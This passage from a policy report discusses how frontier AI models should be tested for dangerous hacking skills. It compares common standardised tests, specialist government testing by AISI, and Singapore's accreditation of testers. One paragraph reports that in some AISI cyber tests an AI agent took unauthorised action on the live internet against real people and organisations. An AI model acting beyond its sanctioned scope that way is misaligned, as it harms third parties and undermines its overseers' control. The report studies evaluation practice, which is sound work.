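- who graded the results, and how often the graders disagreed

AISI's account of Zero Energy already contains most of this, so outsiders can argue about its result in detail. The comparison with an older model is particularly useful. If testers replace the questions every three months, as with the rebuilt ExploitBench, a rise from 39% in December to 45% in March may reflect easier questions. If GPT-5.6 Sol takes both versions, readers can see how much the test's difficulty has changed.

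A standard could also set rules for sample size without fixing a number. AISI's free software, optstop, continues a test while the estimate is uncertain and stops when it is precise or stable enough. For rare failures, the sample-size calculation is the same everywhere, and a shared formula would prevent mistakes like the one in IMDA's Starter Kit.

Others have begun to write such rules. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November covers STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. Neither standard specifies which attack an evaluator should simulate.

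### Standardise now, later or never

Some people want a common test soon, even an imperfect one. China's standards committee, for example, is discussing national standards on AI safety. The strongest argument for a common test is that developers publish few safety results unless they are required to, as the scarcity of public results for Chinese models shows. A common test would let officials compare models, and companies would know in advance what the authorities expected.

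An old test can also stay useful after the best models have nearly solved it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones, so it is of little use for measuring the best models, but it still separates weaker ones. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 does about as well on it as Claude Opus 4.5, and AISI estimates that open models are about seven months behind the leading closed systems on this test. A regulator could use a retired range like this one as an inexpensive first screen. Any model that completed it would go to specialists for a proper evaluation, but failing it would not certify a model as safe.

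The danger is that officials would treat a pass as a certificate anyway. This has already happened in a milder form in China, where the police had to remind companies that a filing is not proof of safety. A frontier developer that had passed a two-year-old hacking test could truthfully tell customers that it met the national standard.

The opposite view is that only specialist government teams should test frontier models, and that they should be free to change their methods as needed. AISI is the best example. Its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body in late 2025, according to the UK government (2025), and by then AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. Such a team can keep its tests secret, get access to a model before release, and make judgements that no checklist would produce. The classified American benchmark for hacking skill relies on much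 the same idea.

Specialists make mistakes too. In July, AISI ran 122 tests with seven models, and in ten of the tests an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. A new team in a smaller country, or a commercial firm with its first contract for such work, would probably do worse than the largest government team. Capacity is also limited. Thirty systems in two years is about 15 a year, far fewer than the 48 that a handful of busy developers could release. METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited.

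Outsiders also have to take a secret test on trust. If a classified test keeps a company's model off the market, the company can't check whether the testers made an error like AISI's with the router. If the public hears only that a model passed, people can't tell whether the testers gave it 2.5 million tokens or 73 million.

A standard for the testing method answers most of these objections and still allows specialist testing. Specialists would choose the attack, build the range and replace it when models beat it. The standard would require them to record how they did this in a form that another team could check, with the dangerous details in a confidential annex. Some of the bills in Congress would instead give the testing to independent organisations. The standard would matter even more for these, because a private firm paid by a developer has more reason than AISI to run a weak test.

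### What Singapore's experience supports

Singapore's choices mostly point towards standardising test methods. IMDA has set no general pass marks, and the specification Singapore has taken to ISO covers how to test and report. Singapore also accredits testers for a limited time and for particular kinds of test. This approach would suit dangerous-capability testing well, because a firm that is good at testing chatbots for bias may know nothing about attacking a network or handling information on pathogens.

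Singapore's pilot, sandbox and tools deal with ordinary applications, which limits what they can show about testing frontier models. None of the published work shows that an accredited firm can run anything like Zero Energy. The lack of a published independence requirement would also matter much more if a developer could hire one of these firms to decide whether its model was safe to release. Singapore has also been slow to write test content, even on subjects far easier than hacking.

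The joint exercises offer a more practical approach for small countries. Singapore led the work on fraud, leaks and languages, where it had experience, and left cybersecurity to the British, so it could take part without a cyber range of its own. If AISI reported its results in an agreed format, Singapore's regulators could see how many tokens a model was given, whether its safeguards were off and what went wrong in the test, then decide for themselves whether their banks and power companies needed to prepare.
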